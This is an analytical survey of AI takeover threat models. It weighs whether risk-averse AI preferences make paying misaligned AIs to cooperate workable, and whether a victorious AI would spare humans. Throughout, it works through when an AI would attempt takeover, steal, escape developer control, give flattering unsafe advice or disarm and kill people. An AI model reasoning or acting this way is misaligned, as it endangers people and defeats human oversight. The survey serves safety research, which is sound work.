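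To show that this need not be far-fetched, she considered AIs that want up to n copies of a particular genome. If n is small, a trillionth of the universe is enough to make all n copies, so the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of everything. If n is about as many copies as the universe could hold, the AI values the 10% chance 100 billion times as much as the guaranteed trillionth.

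Salamon argued that an AI with a still larger n might not gamble, contrary to what one would expect. Such an AI might care mostly about a tiny chance, say 1 in 10^20, that strange physics gives access to vastly more resources than the known universe contains. It would then want to run physics experiments. Its chance of a discovery wouldn't grow in proportion to its resources. Suppose a trillionth of the universe gave it half the chance of discovery that the whole would. It would then prefer the guaranteed trillionth to any takeover attempt with less than a 50% chance of success.

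Shulman's coauthored abstract *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* claims that risk aversion about resources is "a convergent result of diverse utility functions", apart from a narrow class of exceptions. If this is right, most goals give an AI a reason to want resources, but few make it value them linearly.

The claim depends more on the strange physics than it might seem. Suppose the universe has room for 10^60 copies, and n is a power of ten whose exponent is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200. A trillionth of the universe would then fully satisfy the 24% of AIs with n up to 10^48. Another 6% would need more than a trillionth, but no more than the whole universe. The other 70% want more copies than the universe could hold, so without the strange physics their goals are exactly linear. This distribution is arbitrary, but I don't know of a better-founded one under which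 linear goals would be rare. The physics argument could also fail if an AI expected humans to forbid the experiments it wanted to run.

Salamon also pointed out that people are risk-averse. In response to a survey question she took from Posner, most people prefer the certainty of a happy life in the United States to a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting 10^100 years. She would take the 10% chance herself, but she thought nearly everyone would refuse if the odds were low enough, such as 1 in 10^20.

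She said that trade is possible only between two extremes. If humans are much stronger than the AI, they don't need a deal, and if the AI is more likely to escape than to receive its reward, it won't accept one. People might also go back on their word, or society might become too unstable to keep it. She thought the scheme was worth investigating, given our situation, but not something to count on.

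### When the alternatives to takeover matter

Carlsmith's framework helps explain why the middle range is different. It adds a fifth term to the takeover inequality for how much the AI objects to what it would have to do to take over.

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at −50 and the peaceful option at 60, and its objections to the means subtract 5 from the value of trying. With a 99.9% chance of success, trying is worth about 95, so the AI tries. Making failure twice as bad would lower that value by only 0.05. With a 70% chance, trying is worth 50, so the AI prefers the peaceful option, and making failure twice as bad would lower the value of trying to 35.

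The number of routes to takeover matters too. Carlsmith argues that an AI that can take over only by hacking data centres or lying, for example, is easier to restrain than one that can choose among many methods. Suppose an AI's scruples have an 80% chance of ruling out any given route, independently of the others. The chance that they rule out every route is 51% if there are three routes and about 0.1% if there are 30. In practice the routes wouldn't be independent, since a strong objection to deceiving people could rule out many at once.

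He thinks the incentives of these weaker AIs matter a great deal, because their work could help make later, more powerful systems safe. Risk aversion is one way to influence those incentives, since it makes a modest peaceful option more attractive relative to a risky takeover attempt.

### The price of cooperation

Forethought published the most developed version of this idea in June 2026, in a proposal by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill. They start with a linear AI that has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. To keep it from trying, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe, giving away most of the future to avoid a violent takeover. The AI might not believe such an offer, and if humans kept their word, it might soon be able to seize the rest.

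Forethought then considers an AI with the CARA utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is in dollars and α is 0.01. Let p be the AI's chance of a successful takeover, q the chance that humans actually pay it if it cooperates, and x the payment. The AI gets nothing if its attempt fails or if humans break their promise. A successful takeover would bring so much that its utility is almost exactly 1, the maximum. The attempt is therefore worth p, and cooperating is worth q(1 − e^(−αx)). The AI cooperates if

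q(1 − e^(−αx)) > p,

which rearranges to

x > (1/α) · ln(q/(q − p)).

If the AI has a 50% chance of success (p) and believes there is a 51% chance of payment (q), q/(q − p) is 0.51/0.01, or 51. The natural logarithm of 51 is about 3.93, and dividing it by 0.01 gives $393.18, so $394 is enough. This is the total present value of the humans' offer, which Forethought calculates would come to about 10 cents a day as a wage.

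The formula no longer depends on the size of the prize. An AI with this utility function would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe, or even of a thousand universes.

The approach would also work with a much less cautious AI. If α is one in a million, the same calculation gives about $3.93 million (Forethought rounds it to $3.94 million). Such an AI would look almost risk-neutral in ordinary dealings. It would be roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,001, so someone who saw it make only small bets could easily conclude that it would also gamble on a takeover.

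The sure amount the AI would want instead of gambling rises in proportion as α falls, until the AI becomes almost linear. If the prize is $1 quadrillion, more than all the wealth in the world today, an AI with an α of 10^−12 would want about $3.9 trillion. With an α of 10^−15, it would want about $967 trillion, or 97% of the prize, compared with 98% for a linear AI.

Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. Forethought imagines an AI that could cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. With an α of 0.01 it would cooperate, but with an α above about 0.07 it would steal. An AI that risk-averse would be very unlikely to try to take over the world, but it would habitually steal small amounts.

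### Logarithmic utility

CARA is an unusual kind of risk aversion. Economists often use the logarithm of wealth instead, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. To allow for zero wealth, let u(w) = ln(1 + w), with w again in dollars. If the prize is W, the AI cooperates when 1 + x is greater than (1 + W)^(p/q).

With a prize of $1 quadrillion and a 50% chance of success, the smallest payments that would secure cooperation are as follows.

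| Chance of payment | Linear AI | Logarithmic AI | CARA AI, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $500 trillion | $32 million | $69 |
| 90% | $556 trillion | $215 million | $81 |
| 75% | $667 trillion | $10 billion | $110 |
| 60% | $833 trillion | $3.2 trillion | $179 |
| 51% | $980 trillion | $508 trillion | $393 |

An AI with logarithmic utility would accept very little if it trusted the offer, but the amount it wants rises steeply with doubt. At 51% trust, it wants about half of everything, about as much as a linear AI that trusts humans completely. The amount also depends on the size of the prize. If there were $10^30 to win in space, the logarithmic AI would want $1 quadrillion even from humans it trusted completely, while the CARA AI would still want $69.

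Forethought recommends a bounded function partly because, if the AI's utility has no upper limit, some prize is always large enough to make it rebel, however much humans offer and however small its chance of success. But the universe may not contain such a prize. An AI with logarithmic utility that was sure of getting $1 million if it didn't rebel, and had a 10% chance of success if it did, would rebel only for more than $10^60. The lack of an upper limit matters much more when the AI has a good chance of winning.

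Forethought argues that a sophisticated AI with CARA preferences would continue to prefer a sure $394 to a gamble for the universe, even after considering all the risks it could take over its lifetime or the average result across all its copies. People often become willing to take a favorable gamble if they can repeat it many times, but a CARA agent that dislikes each of several independent gambles will also dislike all of them together.

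For instance, a CARA agent with an α of 0.01 would refuse a bet with an equal chance of winning $200 and losing $100. It would also refuse 100 such bets at once, even though they would gain it $5,000 on average and the chance of an overall loss is only about 1 in 2,300. Most people would find this absurd. But the agent's preferences are consistent, so nobody can exploit it by offering a series of trades that leave it worse off by its own standards. Forethought concludes that the agent has no obvious reason to change its preferences. I find this convincing for an AI that really has CARA preferences, but an AI that merely had a habit of choosing safe options might well reconsider if the universe were at stake.

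### Where risk aversion stops helping

Suppose the AI's chance of success rises to 60% while the chance of payment stays at 51%. Cooperation is then worth at most 0.51 to a CARA AI, because its utility can't exceed 1. The attempt is worth 0.6, so the AI will attack even if humans offer it the universe.

The linear and logarithmic AIs stop accepting deals at the same point. If humans can't offer more than the AI could take, and a failed takeover is no worse for the AI than not receiving its promised share, then no offer works once a takeover is at least as likely to succeed as humans are to keep their promise. Below that point, the logarithmic AI accepts a much smaller share because it is risk-averse. Humans can make deals possible in more cases by becoming more trustworthy or by making a takeover harder.

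Developers could also give the AI something to lose by failing. If a CARA AI with an α of 0.01 already had $500 and would lose it in a failed attempt, it would keep cooperating until its chance of success exceeded about 99.3%. If it had already spent the money on paperclips that nobody would melt down, it would keep them even if its attempt failed, so it would again stop cooperating once its chance of success exceeded the chance of payment. Developers might therefore get more security from savings that an AI could still lose than from the same amount already spent.

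Past the breaking point, how much a risk-averse AI tries to take depends on which plan is safest. Suppose it has three options:

| Plan | Chance of success | Value to the linear AI | Value to the CARA AI, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quietly steal $1,000 | 95% | $950 | 0.95 |
| Seize $10 billion of computing equipment | 80% | $8 billion | 0.80 |
| Take over the world, worth $1 quadrillion | 50% | $500 trillion | 0.50 |

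The linear AI tries to take over the world, and the CARA AI steals $1,000. But if humans would usually discover the two thefts and take back the proceeds, world takeover could easily be the safest plan, and the CARA AI would choose it too. The CARA AI cares less about how much it gets than about how likely it is to get enough. That usually favors small crimes, but a small crime may not be safe if it leaves powerful enemies in place.

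The same reasoning applies after the AI has won. If it holds $2,000 securely, all the other wealth in the universe would add only about two billionths to its utility. Removing a one-in-a-million chance of losing the $2,000 would be worth almost 500 times as much. Its risk aversion therefore gives it very little reason to take people's land for the sake of the land, but potentially a good reason to disarm them. Risk aversion doesn't limit what the AI takes, though, because more resources always help a CARA agent slightly. It would take everything if it could do so without using resources or running any risk. How much people kept would then depend on how dangerous they were and what the AI would give up by leaving them alone.

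### Whether a deal only delays the attempt

Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs may be too confident of success to make deals. It hopes that deals with earlier AIs will help align the later ones. The earlier AIs might be the same systems at an earlier stage of training, when they know that an apparent opportunity might be a test.

In the online discussion of the proposal, Alex Mallen objected that deals might just delay takeover attempts until they were more likely to succeed. He thought risk aversion could be a good backup if misalignment seemed very likely, a pause was impossible, and the AIs had less than about an 80% chance of taking over, but he didn't want developers to make it their main aim.

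This could happen with the AI whose chance of success rises from 50% now to 70% after one year and 80% after two, then levels off at 87%. Suppose it has an α of 0.01 and thinks there is a 75% chance that humans will pay. Each year it compares making an attempt with taking the payment on offer, and it would lose only that payment if the attempt failed. It accepts $110 now and $271 after a year. After two years no payment is large enough, and it attacks with a 20% chance of failure, compared with 50% at the start. If it thought there was a 90% chance of payment, $341 a year would be enough to prevent an attempt indefinitely.

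So in the first case humans would get two years of cooperation, but would then face an attempt much more likely to succeed. That would be a good deal only if they used the two years well. Thornley conceded, in reply to Mallen, that taking over would at some point become the most reliable way for AIs to get what they want. He thinks humans could buy a lot of useful things before then, such as evidence of misalignment and good safety research.

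Ryan Greenblatt suggested that it might be better for AIs to be risk-seeking. An AI that made an early and probably hopeless takeover attempt would provide dramatic evidence that could persuade people to take the danger seriously. A risk-averse AI might do nothing, or accept deals until other AIs took over. Thornley doubted this for two reasons. First, an AI wouldn't try unless it had a real chance of success, probably above 1%, and humans would have to accept that risk to get the evidence. Second, an attempt that humans stopped early might look like a malfunction, and one that got further would have been more likely to succeed.

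They also disagreed about how persuasive a deal would be. Thornley proposed that anyone with access to a misaligned AI could give it some money, instruct it to donate the money to a particular charity, and see whether it spent the money on something else. Greenblatt thought people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than that. He seems right, but a failed takeover would be a very harmful way to convince people. Greenblatt said he would probably prefer AIs to be risk-averse rather than risk-neutral, perhaps with some risk-neutral ones for experiments.

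His other worry is that training might make AIs cautious about everything, including deals. A misaligned AI that accepts payment to reveal its real goals has to trust that humans won't then punish or retrain it. If it thinks the deal is riskier than staying quiet, it might say nothing and keep working until a takeover looked safe.

### Taking over to be safe

An AI that hates risk might want to control the world because the world is risky. Forethought gives the example of an AI that wants to create blue paperclips and prevent red ones. The AI's score, s, is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones, and its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01s). It can gain at most 1 from blue paperclips, but 2,000 red ones would lower its utility to about −485 million. It would therefore reject an almost certain supply of any number of blue paperclips if the offer carried even a one-in-100-million chance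 of 2,000 red ones.

Now suppose there is an independent 20% chance of a catastrophe, 2,000 red paperclips, that only a successful takeover could prevent. A takeover attempt has a 50% chance of success, so it halves the chance of catastrophe to 10%. If the AI cooperates, the chance stays at 20%, but it has a 51% chance of getting enough money for 394 blue paperclips. Cooperating therefore carries a 9.8% chance of catastrophe without payment and a 10.2% chance of catastrophe with payment.

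Forethought finds that the AI still cooperates. With 394 blue paperclips to partly offset the 2,000 red ones, the catastrophe is only about a fiftieth as bad for it. If it cooperates, its expected loss from catastrophe equals that of a 9.998% chance of the full disaster, slightly less than the 10% chance it faces if it rebels. The margin is tiny because $394 was barely enough to begin with. If humans offered $800, the equivalent chance would be about 9.8%.

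This result assumes that the AI can still use its payment if the catastrophe happens. In this example, no payment would persuade the AI to cooperate if the chance of a catastrophe making the payment useless were above about 2%. If the AI were 99% sure of being paid, that limit would rise to almost 50%. Forethought's reply is therefore much stronger when the AI trusts humans a lot than when it trusts them just enough to cooperate. It is also stronger for catastrophes that the AI can offset in advance, for example by making blue paperclips this week, than for ones that destroy whatever it has made.

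What counts as a catastrophe depends on the AI's goal. Forethought gives the example of a risk-averse AI that cares only about human welfare. Such an AI might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly improve people's lives but slightly raise the chance of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a small risk of something worse, without wanting any resources for itself. Forethought therefore advises against giving CARA preferences to an AI that maximizes welfare without being constrained by rules and instructions.

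A related concern is that humans make the future unpredictable. Suppose an AI that dislikes variance spends its wages on paperclips. Its spending will change where people are and when, and so which children are born, and those children could greatly affect how many paperclips people make in future. This would matter much less if the AI controlled the world, so it has a reason to take over.

Forethought calculates that this reason is very weak. Suppose a successful takeover would yield 1,000 extra paperclips, each costing a dollar. Without the unpredictability, the AI needs a payment of $392.95 to cooperate. With any amount of unpredictability, it needs at most $393.18, or 23 cents more. A successful takeover would remove the unpredictability, but a failed one would leave the AI exposed to it without any payment. The AI has a 50% chance of ending up in that position if it attempts a takeover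 and a 49% chance if it cooperates. The more it dislikes being exposed and unpaid, the more this difference favors cooperation.

The calculation assumes that the future is equally unpredictable whether the AI cooperates or fails. If humans reacted to a failed takeover by banning the technologies the AI most feared, failure might leave it with a safer future than cooperation would. In this example, if the harm from unpredictability were very large, and even 2% smaller after a failed attempt, no payment would be guaranteed to be enough. If the AI had a 90% chance of payment, the harm would have to be about 80% smaller to have the same effect.

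Elliot Callender argued that a sufficiently strong AI would see humans themselves as the danger, and that a decisive takeover would be the best way to reduce it. Another commenter, cubefox, pointed out that Forethought's calculations assume payment is more likely than a successful takeover, which would not hold for sufficiently powerful AIs. Thornley agreed that this was true of extremely powerful AIs. So it seems that as long as a takeover is risky, a better offer from humans can usually outweigh the AI's motive to reduce the danger they pose. Once a takeover is safe, the same motive gives the AI a reason to take over and to leave humans as little power as possible.

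Wei Dai raised a version of the problem that doesn't depend on great power. Developers might destroy an AI's savings through error, institutional decay or a change in politics. That danger continues for as long as they control the savings, whereas an AI that escapes risks detection only once. Suppose the developers have a 1% chance each year of wiping out everything the AI has, and an escape attempt has a 5% chance of failing. Over ten years, staying carries about a 10% chance of losing everything, so escaping looks safer.

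Thornley replied that a CARA AI would not look that far ahead, because at any moment it wants only about $400 more than it has. If it earned $10 a day, it would get that in 40 days, with only about a 0.1% chance of disaster in that time. This answers the objection if nothing can take away what the AI has already bought. But if its goal requires its savings or paperclips to survive for decades, a disaster in year nine matters too, and Wei Dai's comparison is the right one. Diminishing returns on money don't guarantee a short planning horizon, so it has to come from the AI's goal.

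### Rivals and winner-take-all conflicts

Other AIs could make waiting dangerous. One commenter on the proposal imagined an AI that has just become capable enough to understand its situation and knows that similar AIs elsewhere may reach that point within days. If one of them takes over before it does, the first AI may lose everything, so seizing power could be its best option even with a substantial chance of detection.

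Suppose an AI has a 55% chance of taking over if it tries and a 75% chance of being paid if it cooperates. With an α of 0.01, it would cooperate for about $132. Now suppose there is also a 30% chance that a rival takes over before the AI can use its payment. Its chance of benefiting from the payment falls to 52.5%. If its own chance of taking over is still 55%, no offer can stop it from attacking.

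But the rival would probably also make the AI's takeover harder. If it reduced the chance of success by 30% as well, to 38.5%, the AI would still cooperate for about $132. Rivals therefore make an attack more attractive only if they reduce the AI's chance of benefiting from the payment by a larger percentage than its chance of taking over. This may well be the case for an AI that has a head start but expects to lose it. Paying such an AI quickly would help, because it could spend the money before a rival took over.

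Steven Byrnes described a case in which an AI's preference for quick payments does harm. Humans ask a risk-averse AI how to align a much more powerful successor, and they will pay it $500 if they accept its plan. They will certainly accept an unsafe plan that flatters them, but the successor will then go rogue and crush the AI. They might reject an honest plan. The AI's preference for certain money makes it less likely to rebel, but it also makes the flattering plan more attractive, so humans can't fix the problem just by making the AI more risk-averse.

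Thornley's answer was to pay the AI for good behavior whether or not humans accept its plan, and to add a bonus if they later find that its advice was good. The honest plan then dominates the flattering one. But if an AI with an α of 0.01 is already sure of $500, the bonus can add at most 0.7% of its maximum utility. If honesty carried a 1% greater risk of losing the $500, the AI would prefer to flatter. The bonus would therefore need a very reliable promise that the AI won't lose its pay for honest but unwelcome advice.

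Wei Dai's other objection was that an AI that is risk-averse about outcomes needn't be risk-averse about resources. For example, an AI might be at war with an enemy that loves red paperclips, and the war will end with either no red paperclips or a universe full of them. A little more money doesn't help the AI if it is certain to lose. But near the point where victory becomes plausible, each extra dollar could be worth more than the one before.

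For example, suppose the AI has no money and needs $1 billion to win. It can have $400 million for certain or a 50% chance of $1 billion. Its utility function over paperclips is the same cautious one as before, but it takes the gamble because $400 million would guarantee defeat. In a conflict like this, a sure share is worth very little if it leaves the AI too weak to defend itself, so wanting to avoid defeat makes the AI aggressive.

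Thornley accepted this reasoning for an AI that believes it can avoid catastrophe only by winning an all-out war. He thought such a belief was unlikely, and that even a fairly small probability that resources could soften the catastrophe would restore risk-averse behavior. In the example, a small probability isn't enough, because the gamble gives the AI a 50% chance of winning and avoiding the catastrophe. The AI should take the $400 million only if the money has more than a 50% chance of softening defeat. Against a gamble with a 5% chance of victory, a 6% chance would be enough.

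It is unclear how many real conflicts would have such a threshold. Wars between states often end in settlements, and the losers usually keep something. But a race to build the first system that nobody can challenge might have a threshold, and several AIs or governments might believe it had one even if it didn't. An AI that believed this could take large risks to win, even if it were very risk-averse about what happened afterwards.

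## Weighing what it costs an AI to leave humans land and power

Suppose humans can no longer stop the AI, and it has a use for everything it can reach. Whether any humans survive, and how much land they keep, then depends on how much the AI would lose by sparing them and whether it has any reason to accept that loss.

### The price of a sunlit Earth

An AI that wanted all of the Sun's energy might build a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical swarm of collectors that surrounds a star and captures nearly all its light. If it left a gap so that the Earth still had daylight, it would lose only the light that the Earth intercepts. With R for the Earth's radius and d for its distance from the Sun, that share is

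πR²/(4πd²) = (R/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 1 part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares it to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion.

Bare survival takes even less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or about 5 millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Farming wastes most of the sunlight it uses, so people who grew their own food would need much more, but still only part of what the Earth receives.

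The Sun is also only one of about 2 × 10²¹ stars that our radio signals could ever reach, according to the astronomy paper *A Map of the Universe*. If each of them shone like the Sun, the Earth's sunlight would be about 2 × 10⁻³¹ of their total light. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, so the true share is somewhat larger, but still tiny.

### What delay costs

These figures don't account for the AI's expansion starting on Earth. If sparing humans delays the first probes, the AI can reach less of the universe. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) explains why. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away from us, so even a probe that left today at the speed of light could reach only those that are now within about 16.6 billion light years. Each year of delay shortens that distance by one light year. Since volume grows with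 the cube of distance, a year's delay shrinks the reachable volume by about 3 parts in 16.6 billion. The fraction is the same for slower probes, because their range and the distance they lose shrink in proportion.

| What the AI gives up | Share of what it could reach | In stars |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's sunlight, forever | 2 × 10⁻³¹ | Less than a billionth of one |
| One day's head start | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 billion |
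| One month's | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 30 billion |
| One year's | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 360 billion |

A patient AI that left the Earth its sunlight forever would lose about as much as if it delayed its expansion into space by 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. Nearly all of what it would lose by sparing humans therefore comes from the delay that sparing them causes.

Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI could launch sooner by burning the biosphere for fuel. Living matter on land holds roughly 23 years' worth of the world's current energy use, which would greatly help an industry of today's size. But an AI whose collectors in deserts, at sea or in orbit received as much sunlight as falls on land would gather that much energy in ten days, and a finished Dyson sphere would gather it in about 40 microseconds. Burning the forests would therefore help for a short period at the start and hardly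 at all later.

Waste heat is probably the bigger problem. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who answered Soares in the comments on the essay, thinks that an industrial boom would be much more likely to ruin the climate than a Dyson sphere would be to freeze the planet. Nearly all the energy that an industry uses ends up as heat, whether or not it emits any carbon. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the resulting warming with a simple energy balance:

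ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1.

Here T₀ is the planet's average temperature without the extra heat (about 288 kelvins), ΔT is the warming, Q is the waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, S is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere (about 1,361 watts per square metre) and A is the share of that sunlight the planet reflects (about 0.3). Humans now produce about 0.04 watts of waste heat per square metre, which warms the planet by about 0.01°C. Warming it by 10°C would take about 870 times as much waste heat.

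| Yearly growth in energy use | Years until waste heat alone adds 10°C |
|---|---|
| 1% | 680 |
| 3% | 230 |
| 30% | 26 |
| 100% | 10 |

Balbi and Lingam conclude that if energy use grew by about 1% a year, an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. Their model is crude, since it holds the atmosphere and the share of sunlight the planet reflects fixed, but exponential growth makes the dates fairly insensitive to these simplifications. An AI whose industry doubled every year would make the Earth dangerously hot within about a decade, even if it had no wish to harm anyone. Solar power would help, because the planet would have absorbed much of that light anyway. By their formulas, panels that reflect 10% of the light add only about 0.22 watts of heat for each watt they collect.

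If the AI keeps the planet cool by limiting its industry on Earth to a tenth of the size it would otherwise have reached before moving into space, it gives up log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings. That delays it by at most 3.3 months if its industry doubles every month, or 3.3 years if it doubles every year. It could make up some of the delay by growing in orbit instead. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by more like a month than a year. Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research put the delay at probably under a month and very likely under a year. Christiano also estimates that an AI could increase its resources by between 1 part in a billion and 1 part in a trillion by killing everyone. A month's delay would reduce them by 1 part in 66 billion, which is in the middle of that range.

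This estimate assumes a patient AI with no competitors. If the AI discounted the future at even 1% a year, a month's delay would reduce what it expected to get by about 0.08%, which is 55 million times the share that a perfectly patient AI would lose.

Competition could make an AI lose much more by sparing humans. Suppose two AIs are racing to claim the universe, each doubles its industry every month, and they will divide everything in proportion to their industry. An AI that pauses for a week to move people to safety ends up with 46% instead of 50%. If it pauses for a month, it gets a third. Christiano thinks a war or race of this kind is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Either AI might kill billions of people whom it would have spared if it had no rival, unless the two could agree to wait.

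### Whether an AI would pay a small price

Soares's essay is about an AI that is completely indifferent to humans and other sentient life. He makes the same argument that he and Benson-Tilsen made in reply to Tipler, that such an AI can take the Earth's resources as well as those of space.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with Arnault, who could easily afford to give you $77 but won't unless he wants to. Humans can't count on buying their sunlight either. Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade in hot dogs and buns saves the more productive country one hour of work out of 26 and the less productive country five out of 50. But the example assumes that the less productive country's people keep their land. If the more productive country could take the land and work it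 more efficiently, it might gain far more than an hour. To keep their land and sunlight through trade, humans would have to produce something worth more to the AI than what it could make itself with the same sunlight and matter, which is unlikely if it can build better workers.

One good objection to the comparison, from the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, is that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. That is about 0.06% of his fortune, more than a million times the share of its sunlight that the AI would give up. Yudkowsky's answer is that Arnault gives for his own purposes. Even if he spent $77 on things at random, he would run out of money after about two billion of them, far fewer than the number of things he could spend it on. Another commenter replied that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, which is a smaller request than a gift. This seems right about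 people, since many who wouldn't give a stranger $77 would never steal it from him either. But it applies to the AI only if the AI has some reluctance to take what belongs to others, and Soares assumed that it has none.

Christiano's main disagreement is with that assumption. He says most human societies would spend more than a trillionth of their resources, or about $100 a year for all of humanity, on any number of odd goals, including respect for gods that hardly anyone believes in. He thinks an AI's preferences are likely to be at least as messy as ours, and he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that it wouldn't care about us at all. When sparing humans takes such a small share of resources, even a tiny preference decides the matter. He accepts that a tiny preference for a world without humans would be just as decisive.

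In the *Transcript* of his follow-up interview with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would need to care about humans only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare them. He thinks this hardly helps, because making an AI care slightly is as hard as making it care completely. He compares the task to writing a computer system that usually runs DOS, an early operating system, but occasionally runs Windows 11, which would still require someone to write all of Windows 11.

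The comparison works if sparing humans requires a full understanding of what is good for them, but it might require much less. One can leave a nesting bird alone without knowing what makes a good life for a bird. A commenter on Soares's essay suggests that an AI trained on human culture might well acquire a respect for the boundaries of other beings, which would keep it from trampling on existing humans but wouldn't lead it to create new ones. Such respect seems easier to acquire by accident than a detailed concern for human flourishing, though it might leave humans with nothing better than survival on a small patch of land.

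Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like humans. He expects it to build an improved version of that thing instead of keeping existing humans, much as people who wanted to save nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. An AI whose concern took this form could do worse than kill people. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complains that people like Christiano, who talk about AIs keeping humans alive, hardly mention outcomes worse than death. Only some kinds of slight interest in humans would therefore help them, and if messy preferences probably include some regard for us, as Christiano argues, the harmful kinds become more likely as well as the helpful ones.

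The AI might also spare humans because it could one day meet aliens who would pay for living humans or be reluctant to deal with an AI that had killed its makers. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compares this to storing an old painting for a dollar a year in case a collector turns up. If sparing humans takes 1 part in 66 billion of the AI's resources, a one-in-a-million chance of meeting a buyer is enough if the buyer would pay at least 1/66,000 of those resources. But the buyer might be equally happy with stored scans of human brains, which would take fewer resources to keep. Greenblatt guesses that keeping people only as uploads, or digital copies of their minds, might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources or less.

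Christiano and Greenblatt also mention stranger forms of trade. People elsewhere who control their own future might simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward those that treat humans kindly. Since an AI that had won couldn't be sure it wasn't in such a simulation, it might spare humans as a precaution. A related idea is that an AI might cooperate with distant agents who reason as it does, expecting them to do the same. Soares says this idea has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has tried to examine it. He thinks it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he doesn't think this answers someone who asks why the AI wouldn't just leave us alone.

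### How much the AI would have to care

Both sides tend to describe what the AI would give up as a share of its resources, but for a linear AI it may be more useful to count stars. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses 1 unit of utility for each human killed and gains 1,000 units for each star it can use. It would lose 8 billion units by killing eight billion people, which is more than it would gain from the Solar System but much less than it would gain from the reachable universe. The commenter concludes that this AI would slow its industry to avoid killing people but wouldn't give them any stars.

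However, a month's delay loses the AI 30 billion stars, or 30 trillion units at 1,000 units per star. This AI would wait only about 12 minutes. To wait a month, it would have to value each human life at nearly four stars, or 4,000 units. That is enormous concern by ordinary standards, though still a tiny share of everything the AI wants.

So it matters a great deal whether the AI's concern for humans grows with its wealth. If it spends a fixed share of what it has on minor wishes, as people and charities roughly do, a billionth is enough. If its concern for each person is a fixed amount and its other goal is linear in resources, that concern will probably be too small for it to leave humans land and power. Christiano's comparison with human societies supports the first possibility, but humans usually value additional wealth less as they get richer, which makes small acts of generosity easier.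 An AI with a linear goal would value additional wealth just as much however rich it became.

An AI with satiable goals loses little by leaving humans land and power. If it is patient and wants a million paperclips, or even a million stars, waiting a month to spare them doesn't reduce what it ends up with. It only has to take more care and accept any risk it runs in the meantime, so even a very weak moral reluctance to take everything would be enough to stop it.

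### Estimates of the death toll

Christiano thinks the probability that a takeover would kill billions of people is nearer 50% than 99%. He adds that Soares's essay does a poor job of explaining why it isn't nearer 1%. In the same discussion, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people. He later lowered this to about 20%, and gave a 40% chance that a takeover would kill more than half.

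In notes from 2025, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of extinction. He thinks the AIs would be about 85% likely to have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He sees about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, because the AIs were impatient, were racing each other or never got round to acting on something so minor. Allowing for the chance of a stronger motive, he puts extinction through industrial expansion at 15%. He adds about 4% for AIs that want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and 5% for the takeover itself wiping out humanity if industrial expansion didn't.

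Levin, answering Greenblatt in 2026, expects about 89% of people to die if there is a takeover. His overall forecast for superintelligence gives a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1% of people, a 29% chance of extinction or of a few survivors in something like a zoo, and an 8% chance of anything in between. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill a third or half of the passengers. Similarly, hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise quickly. He also expects a rogue AI to be much less rational than people assume when they calculate how much of the universe it would lose by sparing humans.

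None of these percentages is based on data about takeovers, so I put more weight on the reasons behind them. Levin's main reason, that humans would fight back and the AI would exterminate them to end the threat, is strong if people still have the means to fight. If the AI had already disarmed them without killing many, they might be as angry as Levin expects but unable to do much about it. Whether there is a stable outcome between freedom and extinction depends largely on whether the AI can disarm people this way.

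### Land without power

Soares gives another reason for an AI to kill everyone, besides the value of their land or atoms. Humans who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival even if humans themselves were not. He thinks taking people apart would be easier than monitoring them well enough to stop every attempt, since they would be trying to evade the monitoring.

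The danger of letting humans live could easily matter more to the AI than what it would gain by taking their land. Suppose there were a one-in-a-billion chance that surviving humans would eventually take everything from a linear AI. On average, the AI would lose a billionth of its resources, about 66 times what it would lose from a month's delay. The average loss would be smaller than the loss from the delay only if the chance were below 1 in 66 billion.

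The AI could reduce the danger by controlling people instead of killing them. In the discussion of Soares's essay, Carl Shulman says that several superintelligent police for every human would take only a small share of the AI's resources. If each person had ten such guards, and each guard used a kilowatt, which is a generous estimate, the total would be 80 terawatts. That is about four times the world's current energy use but only 0.05% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, and as waste heat it would warm the planet by about 0.05°C. Christiano argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans far below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

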